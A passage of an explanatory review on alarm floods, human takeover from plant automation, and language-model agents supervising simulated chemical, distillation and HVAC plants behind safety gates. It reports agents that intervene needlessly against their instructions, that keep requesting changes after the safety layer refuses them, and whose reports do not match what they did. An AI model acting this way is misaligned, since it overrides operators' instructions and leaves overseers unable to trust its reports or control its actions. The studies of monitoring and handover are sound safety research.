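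The participants had little control-room experience, and one session is too short for alarm fatigue to develop. But the result for prioritized alarms plausibly applies to real operators, who also have to find the important alarm in a long list.

### When automation lets go during a flood

An alarm flood is particularly dangerous when automation hands over control, because the same fault often causes both. For example, a failed sensor or a violated limit can set off alarms and also switch a controller to manual or disable an AI agent. The operator then has to find the handover notice among the alarms.

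An operator at Toledo recalled feeling overwhelmed when "almost everything's in manual and alarms are still just pouring in." With so many controllers in manual, the operators had more valves to adjust by hand when they had the least time to do it. CSB doesn't say how the controllers came to be in manual.

A rough calculation shows how long a notice could wait. During the last hour at Toledo, the console received at least 48 alarms every ten minutes. Suppose that the heated tank's operator faces the same rate and the agent loses control five minutes after the flood begins. The notice arrives behind 24 other alarms. If the operator takes them in order at 49 seconds each, reaching the notice takes

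24 × 49 = 1,176 seconds

or almost 20 minutes from the start of the flood. The tank has then been without its agent for about 15 minutes. If the agent left the temperature at 84 °C and it rises by half a degree a minute, it passes the 88 °C alarm limit after eight.

Real operators don't work through alarms in order, and a high priority should move the notice up the list. But the high-priority level alarm at Toledo waited at least six minutes. A safer design would show a loss of automatic control in a fixed place outside the alarm list and sound an alarm only if the operator must act soon.

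The choice of fallback mode also affects the operator's workload. If 20 loops drop to manual and each needs checking every five minutes, the operator has to check one every 15 seconds. If the loops' measurements are still good, shedding to automatic instead avoids most of this work.

### Which remedies work?

The best-supported remedy for a high everyday alarm rate is to find the alarms that sound most often and repair, adjust or remove them. Reising and Montgomery report that one site cut its average rate by about 75% in six months this way. Another site first reviewed whether each alarm was necessary, then dealt with the most frequent ones every month. By the third year, alarms sounded about 6% as often as they had originally, even though the site had configured more of them. The companies reported these successes themselves and had no comparison groups, but reductions this large are unlikely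 to be chance.

Sites need to fix alarms as well as measure them. In the consortium's data, consoles had higher average alarm rates when sites checked those rates more often, perhaps because sites watch their worst consoles most closely.

The site that achieved the 75% cut still had high alarm rates after major upsets, possibly because the same alarms kept repeating. In the 75 minutes before the Toledo fire, 203 measurement points produced 765 alarms, and the six most frequent alarms accounted for 47% of them. Two ordinary settings can reduce such repeats. A deadband sets a gap between the readings at which an alarm sounds and clears, like the 2 °C gap on the tank's high-temperature alarm. A delay prevents an alarm from sounding when a reading is over the limit for only a few seconds.

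| Hypothetical improvement at Toledo | Alarms per ten minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 102 |
| Remove the six most frequent alarms completely | 54 |
| Let each of the 203 points sound only once | 27 |

CSB concludes that deadbands and delays would have made the alarm flood more manageable, and that the operators could then have prevented or stopped the overflow. The first claim is convincing, but the second is less so, because even without repeats there would have been 27 alarms in ten minutes, and EEMUA describes 20 to 100 after an upset as hard to cope with.

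Priorities help with the alarms that remain, as the 2025 study suggests, if few of them have the highest priority. Priorities didn't produce a quick response at Toledo, so a plant shouldn't assume that an operator will answer a critical alarm promptly just because it is red.

Suppressing alarms according to the state of the plant can remove whole groups at once. Once operators know that a compressor has stopped, for example, its low-flow and low-pressure alarms are redundant. This is the most promising way to shorten an alarm flood, but the logic has to identify the state correctly. If it wrongly classifies the compressor as deliberately stopped, it may hide the first sign of a fault.

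Operators can also hide an alarm themselves for a limited time, which is called shelving. At 6:06 p.m. at Toledo, an operator shelved two high-level alarms on the tower that was filling with naphtha. Three minutes later, naphtha began to reach the gas drum. The operators had already received the tower alarms, so shelving them may not have changed the outcome, but it removed a reminder from the screen at a critical time. Plants can forbid shelving for the most important alarms and display a list of all hidden alarms.

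An AI filter could learn which alarms matter instead of relying on rules that engineers write, but, like the detector, it would make mistakes. Suppose the detector described earlier runs 100,000 checks, of which 500 involve faults. It raises 475 real alarms and 4,975 false ones, and misses 25 faults. If a filter then hides 90% of the false alarms and only 2% of the real ones, the share of alarms that are real rises from 9% to 48%. But the filter also hides nine or ten real alarms, so the number of faults for which operators see no alarm rises from 25 to about 35. Operators may also check the plant less often once they trust the shorter list.

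Some of the real alarms that a filter hides may be important. At Toledo, the alarm that sounded most often was also one of the best clues, and a filter that had learned to treat constant repetition as a nuisance might have removed it. It would be safer if the filter grouped and ranked alarms instead of deleting them, and if plants tested it on alarms from past accidents before using it. Vendors also claim that AI can warn of trouble before the first alarm, but that is a different task and needs separate evidence.

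The other way to deal with a flood is to make the plant easier to run. CSB argues that shutting down the Toledo unit, or circulating its contents without making product, would probably have let the operators cope with the alarms and find the open valve. HSE likewise criticized the attempts to keep the Milford Haven unit running. Operators need clear permission to stop the unit during a flood. A plant could also set a rule in advance, such as reducing production if a console receives more than 50 alarms in ten minutes and the operators can't identify the cause. The new owner of the Toledo refinery now tracks consoles that exceed a set number of alarms in ten minutes, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary*. Refinery staff review each case and decide what to fix, which should help before the next flood.

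## Can a person take over when automation hands control back?

Suppose the heated tank's AI agent fails and the operator sees the notice at once. No other alarms are sounding, and the display correctly shows that the tank is in manual. The operator may still struggle, because the agent has run the tank for two years and nobody on the shift has operated the steam valve in that time.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that operators find it hard to take over because of how engineers automate plants. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators must monitor the automation and take over when it can't handle a situation. A takeover usually means that something is wrong with the process, so it requires more skill than normal operation, but the automation has removed most of the practice that would maintain that skill.

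An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new value with few actions, while a beginner tends to make it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge points out that this skill deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. On the tank, such an operator might open the steam valve too far and see the temperature overshoot. The operator would then have trouble telling whether the original fault or the correction caused the swing.

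Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. In 1983, many supervisors of automatic plants had run them by hand. Bainbridge reports a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. Those later generations now work in control rooms. In the next nuclear plants, operators may perform few manual actions during routine operation, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*.

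Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant has been doing recently. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. When an agent fails without warning, the operator has no time to do this before taking over. Watching the screen all day doesn't solve the problem, because studies of attention show that people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

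Bainbridge's paper draws on earlier research into skill and attention, but it doesn't report an experiment on takeover. It mentions one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. Bainbridge connects this with how much people value their skill. Boder describes operators who simply preferred manual control, and some of them may likewise have been keeping in practice.

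### What happened when the automation failed in experiments

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of the argument in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, under five levels of automation from none to full. When the system failed, the participants had to decide alone. Those who had worked with full automation were slowest to decide and had the poorest situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what was happening and what it implied.

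In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined this experiment with 17 others. For each experiment, they ranked the arrangements by how much the automation did and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of the results. A correlation of +1 means that the result rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every step.

| Measure | Number of studies | Average correlation with more automation |
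|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

For Endsley and Kiris's experiment alone, the correlation was −0.84 for both awareness and performance after the failure. These are rank correlations, so they measure how consistent the pattern was, not how much worse people did.

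The researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep people involved. The meta-analysis found no safe middle level, but it suggested a boundary between automation that only analyzes information and automation that also chooses the action. In the six studies that compared the two, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. If the boundary is real, an operator who chooses the setpoint using an AI model's diagnosis would stay better prepared than one whose agent chooses it. However, the published table appears to contain such failure results for only two of the six studies, so the boundary is plausible but weakly supported.

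Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 studies used participants who were not students, and they doubt that the results apply to complex plants. *Novices as models of expert operators*, which reports work at the US nuclear regulator's test facility, concludes that students can stand in for experts in identifying workload-related safety concerns. That conclusion does not cover whether students would take over a plant as experts would, since a takeover depends on knowledge of the process.

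Experiments with professionals have given different results. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports on licensed nuclear crews who worked through realistic procedures in a full simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose as software carried out more of the procedure. The amount of automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well crews handled a failure.

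Three of the meta-analysis's four researchers disputed this in a reply. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, point out that the procedure software never failed. The fault was in a valve, and working software could reasonably be expected to help a crew handle it. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a real difference. The awareness test covered which measurements were important, not their current values. When the software did more, the operators' own ratings also showed more out-of-the-loop problems (difficulties that come from no longer being directly involved in control).

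I find the first objection the strongest.

 It matters most for an AI agent, since a crew whose software still works has not had to take anything over.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes another nuclear experiment, a 2009 simulator study that came closer to a real takeover. Automation took a plant from cold start-up to 50% reactor power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. Researchers searched the performance data, videos, logs and interviews for signs that operators had lost track of the plant, and flagged 17 of 144 cases where this had probably happened. After plant experts examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected performance losses were absent.

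These operators had never worked with automation that ran a whole plant, so their skills had not had years to fade. None of these experiments tests Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without use. The nuclear results are a good reason not to assume that every increase in automation harms a trained crew, but they are little evidence that chemical plant operators who last practiced manual control three years ago could take over.

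### How long does a takeover take?

A takeover has four stages: noticing that automation has lost control or is making a mistake, understanding why, deciding what to do, and acting. The process then needs time to respond. The operator succeeds only if

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + process response < time available

For a steady drift, the time available is the distance to the limit divided by the rate of change. Suppose the tank is at 84 °C when the agent fails, the temperature rises by half a degree a minute, and an interlock shuts off the steam at 91 °C. The time available is 7 ÷ 0.5 = 14 minutes. The stages below use invented but plausible times:

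| Stage | Operator sees the handover notice | Operator notices only at the 88 °C alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1 minute | 8 minutes |
| Understanding | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Deciding | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Acting | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Process response | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Total | 11 minutes | 18 minutes |

The same operator, with the same skill, prevents the shutdown in one case and not in the other.

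Measured times from process control are scarce, and they cover different parts of this sum. Reising and Montgomery's average of 49 seconds covers the response to a single alarm, often one with a simple remedy. The six or seven minutes at Toledo cover only the time from an alarm to a radio call. At Three Mile Island, operators took more than two hours just to understand what was happening.

Research on cars has produced many more measurements. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews studies of drivers who take over from automated driving and finds an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Plants shouldn't use these figures, because a driver can usually see the hazard through the windshield, while a control-room operator may have to work out from a dozen trends which pump has failed.

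Ordinary automation can also use up the available time before anyone knows there is a problem. Bainbridge warns that a controller can hide a developing fault by correcting for it. If the tank's heating coil gets dirty, the controller might open the steam valve from 42% to 95% over several weeks while the temperature stays at 80 °C. An operator who then takes over has almost no steam left to add. An alert on the unusual valve position would give days of warning.

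Bainbridge's advice depends on the speed of the process. If the process can safely wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, operators can "buy time" with responses they have practiced until they no longer need to think about them. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. For example, if an agent that cools AI servers fails, fallback control has to take over first, and the operator then checks that it has worked. Safe parking could also give people time to diagnose a fault in a slower process.

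### Can AI advice speed up the diagnosis?

Software might shorten the stages of understanding and deciding. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 47 participants on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Only one of two groups received AI advice while dealing with faults. The software combined a probability model, built from expert knowledge, with reinforcement learning. It detected abnormal conditions, recommended specific values and displayed procedures that changed with the state of the plant. The researchers assessed workload and awareness with questionnaires and also collected eye-tracking, smartwatch and plant data.

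Abbas and colleagues report that the advice significantly improved performance and reduced workload. Their account of awareness is less consistent. They report an increase in the abstract, but warn in the introduction that awareness could fall and that people could rely on the system too much. Both might happen, for example if the advice draws attention to the right part of the plant while people check less for themselves. Checking less would matter more when the advice is wrong.

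This study and Amazu and colleagues' later one share a plant and several researchers, so they are not fully independent. In the later study, adding AI advice to on-screen procedures and prioritized alarms made no significant difference to errors during an alarm flood, so the benefit may depend on how good the operator's other tools already are.

Abbas and colleagues also cite a 2012 experiment in which 32 graduate students used software to identify the right procedure for abnormal conditions in a nuclear plant. Errors and decision time each fell by 25%. This is encouraging because choosing a procedure is part of a takeover, but the students were not controlling a plant that an agent had just handed back.

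In all of these experiments, the person was in charge from the start. When an agent fails, a program that advises the person may fail too. For example, if the agent failed because of a faulty temperature sensor, an advisory program that reads the same sensor will probably recommend the wrong action. Bainbridge adds that people act more slowly on advice than on a plan of their own, and that following advice gives them no practice in working out a solution.

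Abbas and colleagues suggest letting the software automate the recovery, with approval, when it predicts that an operator will fail. Their model predicted participants' success or failure with 95.8% accuracy, but its usefulness depends on how often it would interrupt an operator who was coping.

### Practicing against a controller that makes mistakes

An accident at an air-separation plant in Nanjing, China, shows what can go wrong when automation makes a mistake but stays on. The plant cools air to below −170 °C and separates it into oxygen, nitrogen and argon. It supplies oxygen to a nearby steelworks, whose demand keeps changing. Raising production by about 5% within 20 minutes takes an operator 80 to 100 manual actions, so a predictive controller normally does it.

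*Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes an accident that began when an engineer's calibration left an important argon reading about 2.6% too low. The controller acted on the false reading and began to upset the argon columns. The operators didn't understand its unusual moves and left it on until an indicator of column health fell below 97% and triggered an alarm. They then took over, but their manual control was slow and inefficient, and the indicator fell below 92%, the level at which production must stop. The accident lasted six hours, wasted a large amount of argon and disrupted steel production.

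The operators always had the authority to switch the controller off, but they did not understand its mistake early on and, once in control, lacked the skill to correct it.

Yang and colleagues responded with a training system built around a similar controller. The system can demonstrate a production change, share the valves with a trainee, give advice, or take over when the trainee asks. In its "troublemaker" role, it runs the simulated plant and may deliberately make mistakes, such as aiming for the wrong operating point, coordinating valve movements badly or acting on false measurements. It picks at random from ten modes, nine faulty and one normal, and the trainee has to decide whether to keep trusting it or take control.

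To test the training system, the researchers had it teach one of two novices of similar ability, while the plant's chief operator taught the other. Each took 27 examinations in changing production by hand. The trainee taught by the system did worse in the first eight but averaged 91.7 points out of 100 in the last six, compared with 85.3 for the other.

Both trainees then supervised the controller in three tasks while it made deliberate mistakes. The shortest delay between a mistake and a takeover was 114 seconds. The plant responds slowly and a mistake takes a while to show, so this delay isn't a reaction time. The trainee who had learned from the system took over earlier and scored higher.

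Each group had only one person, so the difference could easily come from the individuals. The researchers also used the deliberate mistakes as the final test and describe no earlier practice with them, so the experiment doesn't show whether such practice helps. The controller made a mistake in every task, so someone who always took control after two minutes would have done well, and the experiment doesn't show whether the trainee would have left a controller alone when it was working properly.

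The idea still deserves a larger trial, because trainees practise what the Nanjing operators failed to do. The mix of exercises would need care. Bainbridge warns against raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators will stop trusting it. A simulator avoids this on the live plant, but trainees who see nine faulty runs in ten may still learn to distrust a controller that is nearly always right.

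### What the rules assume

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Another article requires companies that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

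These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The listed uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An agent that only saves energy in an office building's cooling plant would probably fall outside those uses.

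The law therefore requires more than a stop button, but it doesn't set a test of whether an overseer can complete a takeover before the process reaches a limit. The meaning of "halt" is also unclear for a continuous process, because stopping the tank's agent might leave the steam valve 60% open and the tank still heating.

From January 20, 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation requires that people can correct a machine at all times to keep it safe, if its behavior can evolve and it operates with some autonomy. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate what it is going to do and why in a way operators can understand. This would help with noticing and understanding. But the regulation covers machinery, so it may apply to a packaging machine or a compressor but not to the supervisory software of a whole refinery.

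The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary but fits process plants more closely. It calls for a way back to manual operation and warns that operators who depend on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, a concern Bainbridge raised in 1983.

A plant could run a timed drill to check whether its operators can use their right to override the agent. Trainers would make the agent fail in a simulator without warning and record when the operator noticed, when they took the first correct action and when the process recovered. They would then compare the total time with the time available, for the slower shifts as well as the fastest. If a tank leaves operators 14 minutes and one shift needs 18, that shift can't take over in time, even though it has the authority to.

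Practice may be the remedy. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. On the tank, 20 minutes in a 12-hour shift would take up less than 3% of the agent's running time. The same practice would take up about 19% at a large cooling plant that needs two hours to settle after each handover, so a simulator makes more sense there. Bainbridge notes that a simple simulator can teach a plant's basic behavior, but that operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions.

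For some processes, no amount of practice will make a person fast enough. The plant then needs a conventional controller or an automatic shutdown. If no reliable automatic response is possible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, Bainbridge concludes that the process should not be built.

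## When should an AI agent act, hold back or hand over?

People need time to take over, so an agent should hand over well before the plant nears a limit. But an agent that hands over at every disturbance is of little use to the operator. Holding back is often the right choice because basic controllers correct many disturbances by themselves. Alhazmi's simulation study from August 2026 is the most detailed test so far of how language models choose between acting and holding back.

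### A plant with three kinds of test

Alhazmi used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control researchers have used as a test case since 1993. Gases react in a vessel called the reactor and give off heat. Unreacted gas returns to the start of the process, and the liquid product leaves through a final vessel called the stripper. An interlock stops the plant if the reactor gets too hot, its pressure exceeds 3,000 kPa, or the liquid level in any of three vessels leaves its permitted range.

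The language models supervised a reduced form of conventional control. The basic loops were running, but two groups of prepared loops were off. One group corrects the mix of reactants, and the other cuts production as reactor pressure nears its limit. A model could switch on either group, change setpoints, run a procedure, order a shutdown or do nothing. The comparison was full conventional control, with both groups on from the start.

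The 13 scenarios fell into three classes:

| Class | Scenarios | Under reduced conventional control | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention needed | 5 | The plant stays within its limits for 48 hours | Do nothing |
| Safety gap | 5 | The reactor pressure reaches the interlock every time | Act before the shutdown |
| Quality gap | 3 | The plant can't reach a new product grade | Switch on the loops that correct the mix |

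Alhazmi ran each scenario three times with different measurement noise and used the same 39 runs for every configuration. The models tested were Claude Sonnet-5 at high and low reasoning effort, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

He also tested a scripted supervisor, which followed a fixed table of nine alarm-response rules. It had the same plant summary, permitted actions and safety checks as the language models. If the script does as well as a model, the model's reasoning is probably not what saved the plant.

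Every proposal had to stay within fixed limits on the size and frequency of changes. For setpoint moves and loop changes, a simulator then predicted the plant's next six hours with and without the action. The check rejected any action that would cause a shutdown or bring one forward by more than six minutes. It also rejected an action if the pressure would peak less than 25 kPa below its limit and the peak would be at least 1 kPa lower without the action. For example, an action predicted to result in a peak of 2,980 kPa would fail if the pressure would otherwise peak at 2,970, but pass if it would reach 2,980 anyway. A similar rule covered temperature. After a rejection, the model could revise its proposal once.

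### Few shutdowns, many needless interventions

| Configuration | Runs without a shutdown | Needless interventions | Correct diagnosis reached and kept | Average production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced conventional control | 24 of 39 | 0 of 15 | Not applicable | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 39 of 39 | 0 of 15 | Not applicable | 1,123 |
| Scripted supervisor | 39 of 39 | 4 of 15 | 3 of 39 | 961 |
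| Sonnet-5, high effort | 39 of 39 | 9 of 15 | 22 of 39 | 999 |
| Sonnet-5, low effort | 38 of 39 | 7 of 15 | 24 of 39 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 of 39 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 39 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 of 39 | 12 of 15 | 15 of 39 | 1,058 |

The best models avoided every shutdown, but so did full conventional control and the script. The prepared loops probably explain much of this result. In a separate test without language models, Alhazmi applied one fixed response at the first opportunity in each of 64 scenarios. Switching on the override loops kept the plant running in all 64.

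The models were much better than the script at naming the cause of a fault. This could help an operator who has to arrange a repair, though the study didn't test that. The models' caution reduced production. In the safety-gap runs, Sonnet-5 at high effort kept the average peak pressure 23 kPa lower than full conventional control did, but fed the plant about 19% less raw material.

The models' main weakness was intervening when they should have held back. Across the four configurations, they intervened in 40 of the 60 runs that needed no action, even though their instructions told them to leave self-correcting disturbances alone and they had an exact six-hour forecast of what would happen without intervention. Only one of the 40 interventions led to a shutdown, so counting only shutdowns would miss almost all of them.

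The models could also hold back when they should have acted. In one scenario the operator asked for a lower product grade, and Sonnet-5 at high effort did nothing in all three runs, leaving the product 13.6 percentage points off target. The plant summary listed the target and the measured grade but not the difference between them. When Alhazmi added the difference, the model acted every time and the error fell to 0.2 points. An engineer who sees an agent ignore a problem should check what data it receives before blaming its judgment.

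### How three runs ended in a shutdown

Three of the 156 runs with language models ended in a shutdown, each because of the liquid level in the stripper:

| Model | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet-5, low effort | Mistook a change in the feed mix for a sticking valve, and changed four level setpoints before correcting the mix | The stripper overfilled after 11.6 hours |
| GLM-5.2 | Took five actions against a disturbance that the basic controllers could handle | The stripper ran too low after 16.5 hours |
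| GLM-5.2 | Diagnosed the fault correctly, then half an hour later switched to a feed loss that had not happened | The stripper overfilled after 22 hours |

Alhazmi traces all three to chains of individually permitted moves. Liquid moves slowly between the vessels, so a change may take many hours to have its full effect. In the run that needed no action, GLM-5.2 made its last move at 9.6 hours. The simulator's forecast ended at 15.6 hours, 54 minutes before the shutdown. A longer forecast might have caught the last move, but four earlier moves had already disturbed the plant.

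Alhazmi's account of the safety checks is inconsistent. He writes that all three shutdowns occurred without any rejections, but elsewhere reports that the simulator rejected two proposals in the low-effort Sonnet-5 run. The second statement is more specific and, if correct, makes that run more worrying. The model kept its authority after the check had detected danger twice, because the rule after a failed revision was to take no action and let the model try again at its next decision.

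Sonnet-5 at high effort avoided every shutdown, even when Alhazmi removed the checks. This doesn't show that the checks are useless, because the model could test its ideas in the same simulator before proposing them.

The simulator had access to the exact state of the process and the identity of the active disturbance, which no real plant could provide. Performance would probably be worse with noisy sensors and an unknown fault. The results also come from one simulated plant, and each model attempted each run only once. The models were not compared with human operators, who may also intervene needlessly. Desborough and Miller's operators made hundreds of changes a shift, and nobody knows how many were necessary.

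### When an agent follows the plant off target

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) suggests which jobs suit a language model. In a simulated distillation column that separates two liquids, DeepSeek-V4-Flash set purity targets for the top and bottom products every five minutes, and a predictive controller adjusted the column to meet them.

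When the column had to reach its targets from an unfamiliar operating point, the total error in the worst runs with the language model was about a third of what the predictive controller produced alone. When the column was already on target and only had to resist a disturbance, the error was about ten times larger with the language model. Rosenthal concludes that a language model should plan moves to new conditions and leave routine regulation to the predictive controller. The advice about routine regulation is better supported, because with another model, Nemotron-3-Super, disturbances still caused 1.7 to 2 times as much error as under the predictive controller, but most of the runs from unfamiliar operating points failed.

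The agent handled disturbances poorly partly because it misread its goal. After a 20% increase in feed at one operating point, it treated the disturbed purity as its new target in six of ten runs. If an agent on the heated tank made the same mistake, it would respond to a fall from 80 °C to 79 °C by lowering the setpoint to 79 °C, then to 78 °C as the tank cooled further, and each change would look harmless.

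Rosenthal added a gate that simulated each proposal for 30 minutes and tested it against nine limits. The gate accepted the early steps of the drift, then blocked later ones and kept the last target it had accepted, which had already drifted. This cut the worst error from 11.5 to 0.77, but none of the runs he checked returned to the original target within the hour. Adding one sentence to the agent's instructions reduced the number of drifting runs from six in ten to none. A gate could instead fall back to a target entered by an operator, since the agent's last accepted target may already have drifted.

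Gates can also block good proposals. Of 590 blocks in Rosenthal's main test, 534 occurred because the target purity and its upper limit were both 99%, so the slightest overshoot counted as a violation. In 221 cases the gate blocked the correct target and replaced it with the same target. Another 51 blocks ended the run because there was no earlier target to fall back on. The remaining 318 replaced a target that was off specification. A plant that removed its agent after a certain number of blocks would have to correct such limits first, or it would often remove an agent whose proposals were good.

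### How many tries should an agent get?

Most of these systems let a language model try again after a rejection. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes a loop in which a simulator tests each proposal and a second agent explains what was wrong with it. If the tries run out, control is meant to pass to a cautious fallback or a human operator, but the experiments didn't test this handover. When the tries ran out in a planning exercise, the program kept the last plan, and in a heating experiment it applied the best action available.

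In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) simulated a stirred reactor with three faults and allowed five retries before falling back to a fixed program. GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable action in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. Both are small, older models, so the difference between them is more informative than the scores. With the cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten runs, after about two retries each, while GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only four and failed the other six despite retrying. Retries can correct a slip but don't help much when a model misunderstands the fault.

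Vyas and colleagues count every use of the fallback as a failure, even if the plant keeps running. This is a fair way to score a language model, but for the plant's owner, a prompt handover to a working program is a good result.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), by the same team, suggests a better limit that counts repeated failures of the same kind instead of all failures. An agent that asks for too much cooling, learns that the valve is stuck and then asks for more cooling again is unlikely to improve on the third try, but one that corrects the first problem and then runs into a different constraint may be worth another try. The tutorial doesn't test this rule, but the rule fits the GPT-4o-mini results.

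Retries also use up time that an operator may need. In the 2025 heating experiment, decisions took an average of 34 seconds with real heaters, compared with 12 in simulation, partly because the temperatures kept changing while the model reconsidered. Suppose the heated tank will reach its interlock in 14 minutes and an operator needs 11 to recover it. The agent then has three minutes before it must hand over, enough for five tries at 34 seconds each. If the tank were heating twice as fast, the operator would not have enough time to recover it, and an automatic fallback would have to take over at once.

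An agent cannot correct some faults, however many times it tries. In the simulated acetone plant of *OperAItor*, 18 of 20 fault scenarios stopped the plant when no agent intervened. With three of the study's four language models, the configurations that checked proposals reduced the number of stoppages to between five and eight. But in four scenarios in which the condenser lost cooling, the researchers found no single supervisory action that would have worked. Engineers who know of such faults in advance can have the agent hand over or stop the plant immediately.

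Repeated rejection may also point to a fault in the permissions. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) reports 14 live runs in which language-model agents adjusted real equipment that controls temperature and humidity. The safety layer refused 25 of 61 commands. Eleven of the refused commands were to change the chilled-water setpoint. The agents' plant information recommended adjusting it together with the supply air, but the rules for the run did not allow this. One run stopped after five refusals in a row, when the agent kept requesting changes after using up its allowance. The agents reached their target range in 12 of the 14 runs, and the original settings were back in place after every run. The agents' reports did not always match what they had done, so an operator who takes over should rely on the control system's log rather than the agent's summary.

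The rules after a rejection differ more than the number of tries:

| System | Tries | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Alhazmi | One revision | No action; the model keeps its authority |
| Rosenthal | Two revisions in each five-minute cycle | The last accepted target stays in force |
| Vyas and colleagues, stirred reactor | Five retries | A fixed program takes over |
| *Narrow and Deep* | One run ended after five refusals in a row | The original settings return |

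Only the last two take authority away from the agent. Holding the last value is reasonable while the plant is stable, but during a fault it can leave the agent in control just after it has failed to produce an acceptable answer.

### Rules for handing over

A rejected proposal and a used-up retry limit are easy to detect. Two other signs of trouble are that the plant isn't behaving as the agent predicted and that the agent has little confidence in its answer.

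| Reason to hand over | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Failed validation | An action that would break a limit within the forecast | Slow drift and chains of permitted moves |
| Retry limit | An agent that can't find an acceptable action | A wrong action that passes the checks |
| Prediction error | An unexpected fault, a wrong model or a bad diagnosis | A slow error that becomes visible too late |
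| Low confidence | Conditions unlike those the agent knows | A confident mistake |

Prediction error is the most promising addition, because it could catch the chains that caused Alhazmi's three shutdowns. Suppose an agent cuts the steam and predicts that the tank will cool from 84 °C to 81 °C in ten minutes. If the tank is still at 84 °C then, the agent's explanation is probably wrong. A rule could then stop further moves and hand control to the fallback before the agent tries a second remedy based on the same mistake.

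Alhazmi's models received a comparison of this kind one and two hours after each action but were not required to use it. He now recommends that a large difference trigger an automatic transfer to safe parking or an operator. Vyas and colleagues also recommend comparing the predicted and actual course of slow changes. Neither has tested such a comparison as a handover rule. The threshold would have to be loose enough to avoid transfers triggered by noise, but tight enough to trigger a transfer in time.

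Confidence is easier to measure in some agents than in others. The cooling agent BCOOLER could compare ten predictions and reject actions on which they disagreed too much. A language model can state how confident it is, but a plant would need evidence that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. How often the model changes its diagnosis may be a more useful sign. GLM-5.2 changed its diagnosis 2.56 times per run, more than any other model in Alhazmi's study, and had two of the three shutdowns. Two cases are far too few to set a threshold, but the changes would be easy to count.

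The review *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) treats the division of authority between operators, agents and automation as an open research question. It considers unrestricted action by an agent inappropriate when nobody knows whether the agent's model of the plant is valid. Building systems are no further ahead, and *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) found no language model with unsupervised control over safety-related equipment and no prototype with a built-in fallback controller.

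Stricter rules mean more work for operators. Alhazmi measured this in a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and four scenarios. He calculated the share of the time that the system ran without handing control to an operator:

| Set-up | Share without an operator | Hours in a 48-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator knows the disturbance | 1.00 | 48.0 |
| The simulator doesn't know the disturbance | 0.845 | 40.6 |
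| The simulator knows the disturbance, with a restraint gate | 0.408 | 19.6 |
| The simulator doesn't know the disturbance, with a restraint gate | 0.395 | 19.0 |

The gate was meant to stop needless interventions, but it left the operator in charge more than half the time. Alhazmi doesn't say whether those handovers prevented any harm. Some may have been avoidable, because a plant that can correct itself needs neither the agent nor an operator to act. A better gate would first check whether the basic controllers can correct the problem, and call a person only if they can't.

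### A learned controller on a real column

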